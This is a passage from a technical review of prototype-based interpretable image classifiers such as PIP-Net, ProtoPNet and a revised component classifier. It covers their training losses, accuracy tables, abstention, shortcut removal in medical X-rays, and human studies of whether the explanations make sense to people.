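Nauta and colleagues also wanted prototypes that match what people see. Earlier models learn from class labels alone, which push images of the same class towards the same prototypes. In their example, a model sorts clip-art scenes into two classes, "sun or dog" and "neither". It could learn one prototype that responds to both suns and dogs, because the labels don't distinguish between them. PIP-Net therefore learns its prototypes before it uses any labels.

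In PIP-Net, each number in a latent patch stands for one prototype, so there are no separate prototype vectors. This gives 768 prototypes with a ConvNeXt backbone and 2,048 with a ResNet-50. At every patch, a softmax makes these numbers add up to 1, so a higher value for one prototype leaves less for the others. A prototype's presence score p, between 0 and 1, is its highest value anywhere on the grid. The grid is finer than ProtoPNet's, with 26 by 26 cells for ConvNeXt.

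For the first stage of training, the model receives two altered versions of each photograph, with changes that would not stop a person from seeing them as similar. If z′ and z″ are the values for the same patch in the two versions, the alignment loss is

L_A = −(average over patches of ln(z′ · z″))

The loss is zero only if the model assigns the patch entirely to the same prototype in both versions. If it splits the patch equally between the same two prototypes in both versions, the product is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69, so training favours clear assignments as well as consistent ones.

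A model could make this loss zero by assigning every patch of every image to a single prototype. A second loss prevents this:

L_T = −(average over prototypes of ln(tanh(Σ p) + ε))

The sum runs over the images in one training batch. The tanh function levels off quickly, reaching 0.76 at 1 and 0.995 at 3, so the loss requires each prototype to appear somewhere in the batch but depends little on how often it appears. This allows a prototype for a red beak to be much rarer than one for sky.

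After ten passes through the data, training adds the labels and the head. The head's weights ω can't be negative, and there is no constant. At test time the score of a class is simply the sum of presence scores times weights, x = p · ω. During training, the model first converts this sum:

o = ln(x² + 1)

It then applies softmax to the converted scores. The exponential in softmax cancels the logarithm, so the probability of class k is

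P(k) = (x_k² + 1) / Σ_i (x_i² + 1)

Nauta and colleagues illustrate the purpose of the conversion with three classes that score 1.2, 6.5 and 2.1. An ordinary softmax would give the second class 98 per cent, so removing the weights behind the other two scores would barely reduce the training loss. With the conversion, the second class gets only 85 per cent. Training can still reduce the loss by pushing the other scores to zero, which removes most of the head's weights. Adding a constant to all classes' scores also changes the probabilities. Signed weights therefore can't be made non-negative by the rewriting that works for an ordinary softmax head, and the ban on negative weights is a real restriction during training.

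The table shows how small the resulting explanations are. The number of prototypes per class follows from the share of nonzero weights, and the last column gives the number of prototypes with a presence score above 0.1.

| Data and backbone | Accuracy | Prototypes in use | Prototypes per class | Found per image, for any class (for the predicted class) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, ConvNeXt | 84.3% | 495 | about 5 | 10 (4) |
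| CUB, ResNet-50 | 82.0% | 731 | about 6 | 12 (5) |
| Stanford Cars, ConvNeXt | 88.2% | 515 | about 5 | 9 (4) |
| Stanford Cars, ResNet-50 | 86.5% | 669 | about 4 | 11 (4) |
| Oxford Pets, ConvNeXt | 92.0% | 172 | about 5 | 4 (2) |
| Oxford Pets, ResNet-50 | 88.5% | 346 | about 10 | 8 (5) |

PIP-Net's explanation for choosing a bird species has about four lines, compared with ProtoPNet's ten for one class. Its prototypes are also more consistent. PIP-Net scored 93 per cent on part consistency with a ConvNeXt backbone and 65 per cent with ResNet-50, compared with 46 per cent for ProtoPNet and 14 per cent for ProtoTree, so part of the improvement comes from the backbone.

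Restricting the classifier to a short sheet of positive points probably lowers accuracy somewhat. *ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) lists 88.4 per cent on CUB for a plain ConvNeXt of the same size, about four points above PIP-Net, and 84.5 per cent for a plain ResNet-50. These figures don't isolate the effect of the non-negative weights, since PIP-Net also has a sparse head and prototypes learned without labels.

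### When nothing matches

A classification head without a bias term gives every class a score of zero if no relevant prototype is present. Nauta and colleagues treat this as a decision to abstain. To preserve it, they rejected standard ways of normalising the scores. Batch normalisation, for example, would turn an absent prototype's zero into a nonzero number.

An unfamiliar image does not necessarily produce scores of zero. The softmax values at each patch always sum to 1, so a photograph of a lorry has to activate some of the bird model's prototypes. The class scores can still stay low if the total is spread thinly, since an even spread over 768 prototypes would give each about 0.001. They can also stay low if the patch activates prototypes that no class uses, of which the ConvNeXt model for CUB has 273. But if a patch of the lorry resembles a prototype that a bird species uses, that species'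 score rises.

To measure how often this happens, Nauta and colleagues set a threshold for each class so that the model accepts 95 per cent of images from its own data set. They then gave it images from the other two data sets. The table shows the percentage of these images that the model wrongly accepted.

| Model trained on | Pets | Birds (CUB) | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | – | 12.9 | 0.9 |
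| Birds (CUB) | 8.1 | – | 1.1 |
| Cars | 5.6 | 7.8 | – |

The model thus rejects most images unlike those it was trained on, but it also rejects one in twenty of the familiar ones. The pet model is much worse at rejecting birds than cars, perhaps because birds and pets share eyes and fur-like textures. The test doesn't include bird species missing from the bird model's training data, which would be harder for that model to reject.

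The same property lets the model report two classes at once. If a photograph shows a cat and a dog, the breeds of both can score highly because neither score lowers the other. But the model detects only whether a prototype is present, so it can't separate classes that differ only in how many times a part occurs, as Nauta and colleagues acknowledge.

### Classes defined by something missing

In the clip-art example, Nauta and colleagues say that an easily understood model should have two prototypes, one for the sun and one for the dog, both counting towards "sun or dog". A picture with neither then scores zero for both classes, as does an image unlike anything the model has seen. They do not discuss the resulting problem, which is that the scores cannot distinguish a picture correctly recognized as having neither object from one the model declines to classify.

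A positive-only model can still learn the class "neither" if it has a prototype that can serve as evidence for that class. Suppose every scene contains grass. The model can give the grass prototype a weight of 1 for "neither", and the sun and dog prototypes a weight of 2 each for "sun or dog". A scene with only grass then scores 1 for "neither" and 0 for "sun or dog", and a scene that also has a sun scores 1 and 2, so the predictions are all correct. But the grass plays the same role as the constant in the Bayesian example, since it adds one point to "neither" in every picture. When the model predicts "neither", its explanation would show a patch of grass as the reason, although the actual reason is that no sun or dog was matched.

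This problem arises in practice with healthy scans. "No fracture" is a statement about the whole bone, whereas a presence score measures the best match at a single place. A prototype match can show that one part of the bone looks intact, but not that every part does.

In *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net*, Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues (2023) trained PIP-Net on four two-class medical tasks. It correctly classified 94.0 per cent of hip X-rays and 77.3 per cent of ankle X-rays as fractured or not, and 82.1 per cent of X-rays of other bones as normal or abnormal. It also correctly classified 94.1 per cent of skin lesion photographs as benign or malignant, but 88 per cent of the lesions were benign, and it correctly classified only 67.0 per cent of the malignant ones.

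For the ankle, one of the most important "no fracture" prototypes shows where the shinbone, the fibula and the ankle bone meet. It responds only to X-rays taken from the front, and another prototype covers the same area from the side. Nauta and colleagues, who consulted a trauma surgeon, consider this sensible because the most common type of fibula fracture usually ends at this joint, and a widened gap there is a known sign of injury. Here the healthy class does have a positive feature that a doctor could check, an intact joint, although an intact joint doesn't rule out a break elsewhere.

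In the data set of other bones, the prototypes for "normal" mostly show bones and joints, while those for "abnormal" mostly show metal, such as plates, screws and artificial shoulders. Abnormal X-rays also contain bones and joints, so if an abnormality matches no prototype, the model can classify the image as normal based on parts that are weak evidence of health. This may be one reason the model recognised 91.3 per cent of the normal images but only 72.0 per cent of the abnormal ones. One "normal" prototype responded to rotated text on the X-ray rather than to anatomy.

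*FeaInfNet* (2023), a model for medical images, divides the image into regions and gives each region its own normal prototypes. In a normal image, every region has to be close to one of its normal prototypes and far from all disease prototypes. This fits the meaning of "healthy" better than requiring a match in only one region. In a diseased image, at least one region is far from its normal prototypes, so a failed match counts as evidence of disease, which a purely positive model doesn't allow.

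A prototype can also represent the absence of a feature. *Prototype-based Explainable Neural Networks with Channel-specific Reasoning for Geospatial Learning Tasks* (2026) describes a network trained on artificial images of digits, where one prototype for the digit 5 is a patch of empty pixels. A match with this prototype has the form of positive evidence, even though it detects that nothing is there. This works when the background is uniform. In a photograph of a bird without a wing stripe, other feathers appear where the stripe would be, and they look different on every species.

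### Removing shortcuts

Since each prototype only adds points, anyone can remove its influence by setting its weights to zero, without retraining. Nauta and colleagues tried this on the skin lesion model. About half of the photographs of benign lesions contain a coloured patch, which doctors use to calibrate colours, and none of the photographs of malignant lesions do. The model had learned 43 prototypes related to these patches. It recognised only 9.1 per cent of malignant lesions as malignant when coloured patches had been pasted into the photographs.

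With the patch prototypes disabled, the model recognised 65.7 per cent of malignant photographs with patches, close to the 69.3 per cent it achieved on those without. Accuracy on benign photographs with real patches barely changed, from 100 to 99.9 per cent, although the average number of prototypes in their explanations fell from 13.6 to 2.6. Most of the prototypes in the original explanations had represented the patch, but the others provided enough evidence to classify these lesions.

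In the hip X-rays, by contrast, 20 of the 42 prototypes that counted towards a fracture responded only to one type of view, taken in the emergency room when a patient can't move. Immobile patients often have a broken hip, so the view itself predicts the diagnosis. With these prototypes disabled, the model had no other evidence of a fracture in about half of the images with that view. Those images scored zero for both classes, and the model abstained.

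Abstention is the safer result here because a classifier that counted missing signs of fracture as evidence for "no fracture" could have declared these patients healthy, although they belong to the group most likely to have a broken hip. But the classifier gave these images zero scores only after someone had noticed the shortcut. Before that, it gave them confident scores for a fracture, based entirely on positive evidence.

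### Signs in the networks of 2026

Several prototype networks from 2026 keep the restriction. Janusz and colleagues add a non-negative head, modelled on PIP-Net's, to a frozen backbone. They also tie each prototype more closely to the training data, because a PIP-Net prototype need not correspond to any actual patch. *Part-Set Prototypes for Explainable Mountain Gazelles Sex Classification* (2026) replaces negative weights with zero and omits the constant, so each logit is a sum of supporting matches. *This Looks Distinctly Like That* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also uses non-negative weights but squares each match, so a patch whose features point in the opposite direction to a prototype's can score as highly as a true match. *OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) has no trained head and gives a class's prototypes equal, fixed, positive weights. It then divides all scores by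 the length of the score vector. A match with another class's prototype therefore lowers a class's score, but the division shrinks all scores in the same proportion and can't reverse their order.

Other networks allow negative weights. *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (2026) uses negative starting weights and later penalizes them, as ProtoPNet does. The network for geospatial tasks learns strong positive and negative weights. Lin and Wright (2026), in *Diverse by Design*, state no rule about signs, but they compute each class's score only from its own ten prototypes, so a negative weight could only make a class's own feature count against it. With a DenseNet-161 backbone, their model scored 81.7 per cent on CUB, while Jia and colleagues' model, which has non-negative weights, scored 87.8 per cent. The two models differ in so many other ways that the gap is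 weak evidence about the effect of the weights' sign.

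## 2021–2025: Tests of prototype explanations on people and altered images

A prototype classifier explains a decision well only if the natural reading of its displayed matches is correct, whether its weights are positive or negative. Someone who sees a bird's head next to a prototype of a head will assume that the model scored the heads as similar because they look alike, and that the score came from the highlighted head. Chen and colleagues supported this reading by using ordinary photographs and prototypes to find the patches closest to each prototype, which they said generally show the same concept. From 2021, other researchers altered the photographs, swapped the prototypes and asked people to judge the matches.

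### Moving a match with noise

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues describe two experiments on ProtoPNet in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* In the first, they added noise to CUB test photographs, changing each colour value by at most 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255, too small a change for people to see. A program adjusted the noise 40 times to raise a prototype's similarity at a chosen wrong place and lower it where the model had originally found the match. In one example, a prototype of a bird's head matched the test bird's head before the noise was added and its stomach afterwards, with a higher score. The model still named the right species, so someone checking only its answer would not notice that the explanation no longer made sense.

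To measure how often this works, they took 200 correctly classified photographs and tried to move each of the five best matches. At least one moved in 99.5 per cent of the photographs with a ResNet-18 backbone and in 93.0 per cent with ResNet-34. This criterion is lenient, since success rates of about 65 and 41 per cent per prototype would produce the same figures if the attempts were independent. Training the model on noisy images of this kind cut the measured rates to 34.0 and 27.0 per cent, but accuracy on clean photographs fell by about 20 percentage points, to 56.3 and 58.8 per cent.

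Hoffmann and colleagues' second experiment used JPEG compression, which, unlike this kind of noise, arises by accident. They strongly compressed all the photographs of 100 randomly chosen species and left those of the other 100 unchanged, as might happen if a data set came from two sources. After training, the model's similarity scores dropped sharply on uncompressed test photographs of the first 100 species.

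With ResNet-18, accuracy over all 200 species fell from 80.2 to 44.8 per cent when compression was removed from the test photographs of 100 species. The photographs of the other species were identical in both tests, so the whole loss came from those 100. If they made up half the test set, their accuracy fell by about 71 points. The model had evidently learned to associate compression with these species, and the absence of compression probably counted in favour of the others. Yet the explanations showed only heads, wings and other parts of birds. Compressing a random half of the training photographs of every species largely fixed the problem. Accuracy was then 74.7 per cent on the partly compressed test set and 76.3 per cent on the original one.

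### Pixels outside the box

ProtoPNet shows where a prototype matches an image by drawing a box around the highest values of its heat map. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, tested whether a prototype's score depends only on what is in the box. For each CUB test photograph, they took the prototype with the highest score and altered only the pixels outside its box to lower its score as much as possible. Any change in the score would show that it also depends on those pixels. The table gives the results for four models, all with a ResNet-34 backbone. TesNet is a later variant of ProtoPNet that projects latent patches onto its prototypes instead of measuring distances.

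| Model | Average fall in the highest similarity score | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| ProtoPool | 11.2% | 80.8% | 76.0% |
| ProtoTree | 6.5% | 82.5% | 70.4% |
| TesNet | 3.4% | 81.6% | 75.8% |

In ProtoPNet, an average of 13.5 additional prototypes from other species overtook the one that had matched best. ProtoTree lost the most accuracy even though its highest score fell by only 6.5 per cent, possibly because one changed result can send a photograph down a different path through its decision tree.

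The altered pixels are a worst case, so these figures don't measure how much a background usually affects a score. Much of the dependence is also avoidable. Sacha and colleagues retrained ProtoPNet with grey or noisy rectangles covering random parts of the training photographs. Altering the background then lowered the highest score by 5.0 per cent instead of 23.7 per cent, and accuracy on unaltered photographs rose from 76.4 to 78.6 per cent.

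Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2024), in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, trace the problem to the backbone. They calculated the receptive field of each latent patch, meaning all the pixels that can influence it. In most backbones that earlier prototype models used, the receptive field is the entire photograph. VGG-19 had the smallest average receptive field, about 70 per cent of the photograph. A box around a small part of the photograph therefore leaves out most of the pixels that could have contributed to the score.

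They also object to how the heat map is made. Enlarging a 7 by 7 grid to the size of the photograph assumes that the top left cell describes the top left corner, but nothing in the network guarantees this. To test the enlarged map, they started with random pixels and restored the photograph's own pixels in order of importance on the map until the original similarity score returned. With one VGG-13 backbone, this took 84.1 per cent of the pixels, compared with 13.0 per cent when they ranked the pixels by the receptive fields of the matching patches.

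Their own model, PixPNet, uses backbones cut off at an earlier layer, where receptive fields are smaller. When each latent patch depended on an average of 9.7 per cent of the photograph, accuracy on uncropped CUB photographs was 75.3 per cent. It rose to 79.8 per cent with an average field of 52.5 per cent. The most accurate version reached 81.8 per cent, but its average field was again the whole photograph. Accuracy thus seems to be somewhat lower when the box really contains the evidence, though the backbones differ in other ways too.

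PixPNet also has a simpler head, which adds up each class's ten similarity scores without weights. Carmichael and colleagues count every score and every weight as one element of an explanation. By this count, fully explaining one class score takes 4,000 elements in ProtoPNet, including the deductions, and ten in PixPNet. Explaining why PixPNet scored one species higher than another takes twenty elements, ten for each species.

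### Car parts in a bird classifier

The prototype image shown beside a match can also mislead. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) trained ProtoViT, a prototype model with a transformer backbone, to recognise the bird species in CUB. They then replaced its prototypes with the most similar patches from photographs of cars and adjusted the classification head to the new scores. The best version's accuracy fell only from 87.2 to 85.7 per cent, while the smallest version's fell from 84.5 to 77.8. The explanations now matched birds to cars; for a least auklet, the most important match paired the bird's eye with a headlight, with a similarity score of 3.23 out of 4.

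This works because the head uses only a list of similarity scores, not the pictures. A headlight's vector can separate species as well as an eye's vector if the two are close together in the latent space. Good accuracy is therefore no evidence that the prototypes show parts of birds.

The same experiment also used photographs of 13 bird species that are not in CUB, and the best version scored 85.6 per cent with patches from these birds as its prototypes. This result is more worrying than the one with cars because few readers would recognise that the patches came from the wrong species, whereas anyone would notice a car in a bird classifier's explanation. Such a swap requires full access to the model, but it shows how little the displayed picture has to do with the calculation.

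PIP-Net has no projection step, so this kind of swap doesn't apply to it. But Baniecki and Biecek found that someone who controls its training can make a small mark in an image change the diagnosis without the explanation revealing the mark. They also failed to reproduce PIP-Net's ability to reject unfamiliar images. Their versions, trained on skin lesions or bone X-rays, accepted about 65 per cent of bird photographs as familiar, whereas Nauta and colleagues had reported at most 13 per cent on other data sets. The medical models also never abstained, apparently because at least one prototype always matched.

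### What people make of the matches

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) recruited 950 online participants to read explanations from four methods, including ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, in 19 studies of 50 people each. Most weren't bird experts, and the researchers hid the species names so that nobody could answer from prior knowledge.

In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. For ProtoPNet, they believed 73.2 per cent of the correct predictions, but also 53.6 per cent of the wrong ones. For ProtoTree, the figures were 66.0 and 62.8 per cent, so the explanations hardly helped them spot errors.

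In the main task, participants saw four predictions for one photograph, each with its explanation, and chose the one they thought was correct. Guessing would succeed 25 per cent of the time. Participants were right 54.5 per cent of the time with ProtoPNet, 33.8 per cent with ProtoTree, and 71.2 per cent with GradCAM, which draws a heat map for an ordinary network after it has made its decision.

Only ProtoTree's version of this task asked people to judge absences. Its full explanations had overwhelmed people in pilot studies, so Kim and colleagues showed participants the model's path up to the last two decisions and left those to them. For each decision, participants judged whether the prototype was present in the photograph, and their two answers selected one of four species. If both answers were independent and equally likely to be right, the success rate of 33.8 per cent would mean that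 people agreed with the model on about 58 per cent of individual judgements, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

That low rate combines judgements of "present" and "absent", so it doesn't show that people have trouble with absence. Either kind of judgement can go wrong if the model's similarity scores differ from a person's judgement of similarity. The participants' similarity ratings had almost no correlation with ProtoTree's scores (0.06, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). They did understand decision trees, since they correctly answered 86.5 per cent of the questions about a simple example.

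Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, criticised HIVE for hiding the similarity scores and for using boxes that often cover more than the matching area. They outlined the area more closely and tested six prototype classifiers on images of birds, cars, and a small set of cats, dogs and their relatives. Their participants, also recruited online, had to pass a qualification test, and they mixed in questions with known answers to catch careless participants.

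In the first experiment, people saw prototypes on their own and accepted 89.6 per cent of ProtoTree's as showing a relevant, identifying part, compared with 65.5 per cent of ProtoPNet's. In the second, people saw each prototype beside the region the model had matched with it in a new photograph. They judged the two similar in only 35.0 per cent of cases for ProtoTree and 40.4 per cent for ProtoPNet. The best model, TesNet, reached 43.0 per cent.

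Davoodi and colleagues suggest that a classifier can be accurate without close matches, because it only needs a photograph to lie closer to the right class's prototypes than to those of other classes. In a side experiment, a TesNet with just seven prototypes, one per class, classified about 88 per cent of the cat and dog photographs correctly, although its matches looked very unlike their prototypes.

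In the third experiment, participants predicted the model's decision from its ten strongest matches, and were right in 96.0 per cent of cases for ProtoPNet and 48.8 per cent for ProtoPool. HIVE's lower figure of 54.5 per cent for ProtoPNet came from a different task. In this experiment, each match was shown with a relative confidence and its class number, and the instructions explained that the AI picks a class according to how similar and how frequent its prototypes are. A participant could therefore count the class numbers and ignore the pictures. The result shows that people can follow how ProtoPNet adds up its matches, but not that the matches make sense to them.

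The experiment also left out every photograph for which the ten strongest matches did not reproduce the full model's decision. For ProtoPool on CUB, ten matches reproduced only about 12 per cent of decisions, and even 100 of its 202 prototypes reproduced only 39 per cent. A short list of matches therefore can't explain most of ProtoPool's decisions. Each of its prototypes also belongs to several classes, which makes counting harder.

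Davoodi and colleagues did not test absent features in any condition. They chose the most important prototypes for the similarity test because less important ones might not be in the photograph, and they left ProtoTree out of the prediction test because its tree didn't fit the design. Neither they nor Kim and colleagues compared the same classifier's explanations with and without absent features, a comparison needed to resolve the dispute over positive reasoning.

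### Learning from a missing cue

That dispute rests on opposite assumptions about how people reason. The best-known relevant finding is the feature-positive effect, which psychologists described in pigeons around 1970. The birds pecked at a lighted key for food. For one group, a black dot appeared on the key only when pecking would be rewarded; for the other, it appeared only when pecking would not be rewarded. The dot was equally informative for both groups, but the first learned much faster. Later experiments found the effect in other animals, children and adults, although some experiments with young children did not.

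Similarly, in visual search, people find a circle crossed by a line equally fast however many plain circles surround it. But they take longer to find a plain circle among crossed ones with each crossed circle added.

These findings support part of the case against evidence from absence by suggesting that people will be slower to notice that a missing part matters. But the pigeon experiment doesn't distinguish between the two meanings of negative reasoning, because the second group would behave the same way whether they learned to peck because the dot was missing or to hold back because it was there. *Mechanisms of object recognition*, which covers research on pigeons, favours an explanation in which the birds learn to hold back. It proposes that animals learn from errors in their expectations, so a bird can only learn to hold back once it expects a reward. This takes longer when the distinguishing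 feature marks the unrewarded pictures, because the bird must first learn to respond to each rewarded background separately, whereas a feature that marks the rewarded pictures recurs in all of them and the response builds up quickly.

This account combines positive evidence from the backgrounds with a penalty for the presence of the feature, much as a weighted sum does, so it needs no term for absence. If it is right, the feature-positive effect is as much a reason for concern about ProtoPNet's negative weights, which penalize presence, as about ProtoTree's use of absence.

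Learning which cue matters is a different task from reading an explanation. The pigeons had to discover by trial and error that the dot mattered, whereas someone reading "no black stripe near the eye" already knows which feature to look for and only has to decide whether it is missing and how much its absence should count.

People make such judgements all the time. *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model* gives the example of a shopper looking for oat milk and a durian, a fruit with a very strong smell. The shopper knows at once that the milk is there, but takes longer to conclude, partly from the lack of smell, that there are no durians. The shopper then sniffs a mandarin and confirms that their sense of smell is working.

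The shopper's conclusion fits the Bayesian analysis in *When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, since a durian in the shop would almost certainly smell. That analysis concerns how much weight people should give an absence once they consider it. The feature-positive effect concerns how readily they learn that an absence is informative, and people who find this difficult may still weigh absences sensibly. Chen and colleagues' preference has some support as a claim about effort, but not as a claim that people can't reason from absence.

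### Checking an absent part

A prototype explanation doesn't show whether the model would have detected a stripe if one had been visible, which a reader needs to know before relying on "no stripe". The experiments on altered photographs give reason to doubt that it would have, because "present" and "absent" come from the same similarity score. If a ProtoTree prototype scores 0.53, just above the threshold of 0.5, the average fall that Sacha and colleagues produced by changing the background would be enough to turn "present" into "absent".

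The earlier Bayesian example shows how such errors affect the evidence. Suppose a part is visible in 98 per cent of photographs of class A and 5 per cent of photographs of class B. The table gives the factor by which the detection result should multiply the odds of A against B, first for a perfect detector and then for detectors that each make only one kind of error, at the same rate in both classes.

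| Detector | Reports the part | Does not report it |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 19.6 | 0.021 |
| Misses the part in 20% of the photographs where it is visible | 19.6 | 0.225 |
| Reports the part in 5% of the photographs where it is not visible | 10.1 | 0.021 |

Missed parts don't change the strength of a match as evidence, because they reduce the number of reported matches in both classes by the same proportion. But they make an absence less than a tenth as strong. Starting from even odds, the probability of A after a report of "absent" should be 18 per cent instead of 2. False matches halve the factor for a match but don't change the factor for an absence. A model whose similarity scores don't follow what people see is likely to make both kinds of error, so its absences deserve no more trust than its matches.

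Absences are also harder to check than matches. A reader can compare the two patches in a reported match and reject it if they look different, as people did for most of ProtoTree's matches. For a reported absence, the reader has only the prototype to look at. What the prototype shows will usually be clear, which may make the step more convincing than it should be. An explanation can't highlight the region of the photograph where the stripe is missing, because the claim concerns all 49 latent patches. For the same reason, the test that alters the pixels outside a box has no direct counterpart for an absence.

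An explanation could still display the patch that came closest to matching and its score. If that patch shows a poorly lit stripe, the reader has found the error. If it shows a foot, the stripe may be missing, or the model may have failed to recognise it elsewhere in the image. To measure how often the model misses a visible stripe, researchers would have to collect photographs in which people can see the stripe and count how many the model scores as "absent".

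## 2024–2025: The revised component classifier and its ablations

Saralajew and colleagues tested one classifier with and without evidence from absence, measuring accuracy rather than comprehension. The classifier revises their 2019 component model. They described it in December 2024 and published it in the AAAI conference proceedings in April 2025. It scored 87.8 per cent on CUB, while a version limited to positive reasoning scored 28.6 per cent. They conclude that evidence from absence explains the gain. Other results, including some of their own, suggest that the limited version scored poorly mainly because of a constraint on its weights and the way it learned them.

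### Full confidence from almost no evidence

The 2019 model divides the image's agreement with a class's plan by the total importance of the components, so multiplying every probability of being required or forbidden by the same factor leaves the score unchanged. In the earlier example, a handwritten 1 scored 0.9 when these probabilities were 1 for the bar and for each of the two curves. If all three were 0.001 instead, each component would be optional with a probability of 0.999, yet the image would still score 0.9 and a perfect match would score 1. The score could then be read as near certainty even though, according to the plan, the class barely depends on any component.

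Saralajew and colleagues object that only certain reasoning should produce a score of 1. They also blame the flaw for poor training, since many different plans can give the same score. To test this, they trained both versions on MNIST without a backbone, so each model compared the raw pixels of a digit with 20 component images. In one experiment, the original version learned several identical zeros but no separate component for 4, 5, 8 or 9. Its plans for these four digits were almost the same, so it could do little better than guess among them. Its accuracy was about 70 per cent, as expected of a model that recognises six digits perfectly and guesses among the other four.

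The revised version reached 77.6 per cent in the same setting. With squared distances, the original scored 81.8 per cent and the revised version 87.4 per cent. The difference shrinks to about one point (95.0 against 95.9 per cent) with the tangent distance, which lets each component represent a family of slightly altered images. The flaw therefore allows poor solutions but does not always lead to them.

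### A fixed budget for each class

The revised model drops the probability of being optional. Instead, each class has a set of priors that sum to one:

p_c = Σ_k b_ck · [ r_ck · d_k + (1 − r_ck) · (1 − d_k) ], with Σ_k b_ck = 1

r_ck is the probability that class c requires component k, and 1 − r_ck is the probability that the class forbids it. The prior b_ck is the share of the class's score that depends on component k. Setting this prior to zero removes the component's effect on the class's score, which replaces indefinite reasoning. A class's priors must sum to one, so they can't all shrink at once.

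A class now scores 1 only if every component that counts toward its score is either definitely required and fully detected, or definitely forbidden and not detected at all. If every r in the plan is 0.5, halfway between required and forbidden, the class scores 0.5 on every image.

In practice, the model directly learns b · r, the credit for a component's presence, and b · (1 − r), the credit for its absence. A softmax makes all the credits of a class sum to one. With 768 components, each class has 1,536 credits.

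Multiplying out the formula gives the weighted sum from the opening section:

p_c = β_c + Σ_k α_ck · d_k

where α_ck = b_ck · (2 · r_ck − 1) and β_c = Σ_k b_ck · (1 − r_ck). A forbidden component has a negative weight, and the constant β_c again holds all the credit for absence.

### A bird with a hidden beak

An invented example with two red birds, the vermilion flycatcher and the cardinal, shows what the constant does. The components are a pointed beak, a broad beak and red plumage. For the flycatcher, their priors are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the broad beak must be absent. For the cardinal, their priors are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and the pointed beak must be absent.

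In a clear photograph of a flycatcher, the detection values are 0.9 for the pointed beak, 0.1 for the broad beak and 0.8 for red plumage. If a leaf hides the beak, the value for the pointed beak falls to 0.1. The table shows what each component adds to the two scores and what happens if the model detects nothing.

| Photograph | Class | Pointed beak | Broad beak | Red plumage | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
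| Beak visible | Flycatcher | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.88 |
| Beak visible | Cardinal | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Beak hidden | Flycatcher | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.56 |
| Beak hidden | Cardinal | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Nothing detected | Flycatcher | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Nothing detected | Cardinal | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |

Hiding the beak doubles the cardinal's score, because the model counts the pointed beak as absent. The flycatcher gets the same kind of credit for the broad beak, so both species profit from a beak that nobody can see. The flycatcher still wins by 0.08. Its lead is

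0.1 + 0.7 · d(pointed beak) − 0.9 · d(broad beak)

and the red plumage drops out because it adds the same amount to both scores. With both beak values at 0.1, most of what remains is the constant of 0.1, the difference between the two classes' credits for absence. A cardinal with its beak behind a leaf would produce the same detection values, and the model would call it a flycatcher.

When the model detects nothing, it predicts the flycatcher by default, just as the 2019 model could default to the digit 1. PIP-Net would give both species a score of zero and abstain.

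### Weights without an upper limit

The fixed budget also addresses a criticism that Saralajew and colleagues make of PIP-Net. PIP-Net's weights can't be negative, but they have no upper limit, so the same presence score can add much more to one class's score than to another's. On CUB, the weights average 14.1 for the blue jay and 8.7 for the green jay. At these weights, a blue jay prototype with a presence score of 0.5 adds about 7 points, and a green jay prototype needs a presence score of 0.81 to add as much.

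The main example is a photograph of a fish crow that PIP-Net classifies as a common raven. Crows have streamlined beaks and small feathers, while ravens have hooked beaks and areas of larger feathers. The component most similar to the photograph shows feathers and correctly points to the crow. A component showing a hooked beak matches less well, but its larger weight for the raven decides the result. Someone who took the closest match as the reason for the decision would expect "fish crow".

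This shows that a reader has to look at the weights as well as the matches. The large weight may still be correct. In the Bayesian example, a part deserves a large weight if it is common in one class and rare in the other, so a moderate match with a distinctive beak can rightly outweigh a close match with ordinary feathers.

The revised model doesn't rule out such cases either. A required component with a prior of 0.5 and a detection value of 0.4 adds 0.2 to the score, more than twice as much as one with a prior of 0.1 and a detection value of 0.9. The budget limits only the total weight, so that no class can gain an advantage from larger weights overall.

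In another error, PIP-Net confuses the summer tanager with the scarlet tanager. The two species have similar heads but differently coloured wings, and a component they share has a larger weight for the scarlet tanager. Saralajew and colleagues expect that weights with a fixed sum would probably have produced a tie. A tie would remove the unfair advantage but still wouldn't identify the bird.

### Accuracy with and without absence

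For the main comparison, Saralajew and colleagues kept PIP-Net's ConvNeXt backbone and replaced its classification head. They trained the new model using the 2019 margin loss with a margin of 0.025. The table shows accuracy in per cent, and the last two rows are for a ResNet-50 backbone.

| Model | CUB | Stanford Cars | Oxford Pets |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net | 84.3 | 88.2 | 92.0 |
| ProtoPool | 85.5 | 88.9 | 87.2 |
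| ProtoViT | 85.8 | 92.4 | 93.3 |
| Revised component classifier | 87.8 | 93.0 | 93.9 |
| The same, positive reasoning only | 28.6 | 25.3 | 69.5 |
| PIP-Net, ResNet-50 | 82.0 | 86.5 | 88.5 |
| Revised component classifier, ResNet-50 | 83.3 | 92.7 | 90.1 |

The revised classifier comes within a percentage point of the 88.4 per cent that Janusz and colleagues list for a plain ConvNeXt on CUB, so it loses very little accuracy. The new head may not explain all of its lead over PIP-Net, because Nauta and colleagues trained PIP-Net for 70 passes through the data, while Saralajew and colleagues trained their ConvNeXt model for 144, with a different loss.

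### Why the positive-only version collapsed

To find the source of the gain, Saralajew and colleagues trained another PIP-Net in which a softmax makes each class's weights sum to one. This is equivalent to the revised classifier without credit for absent components. It did much worse, so they attribute the gain to negative reasoning.

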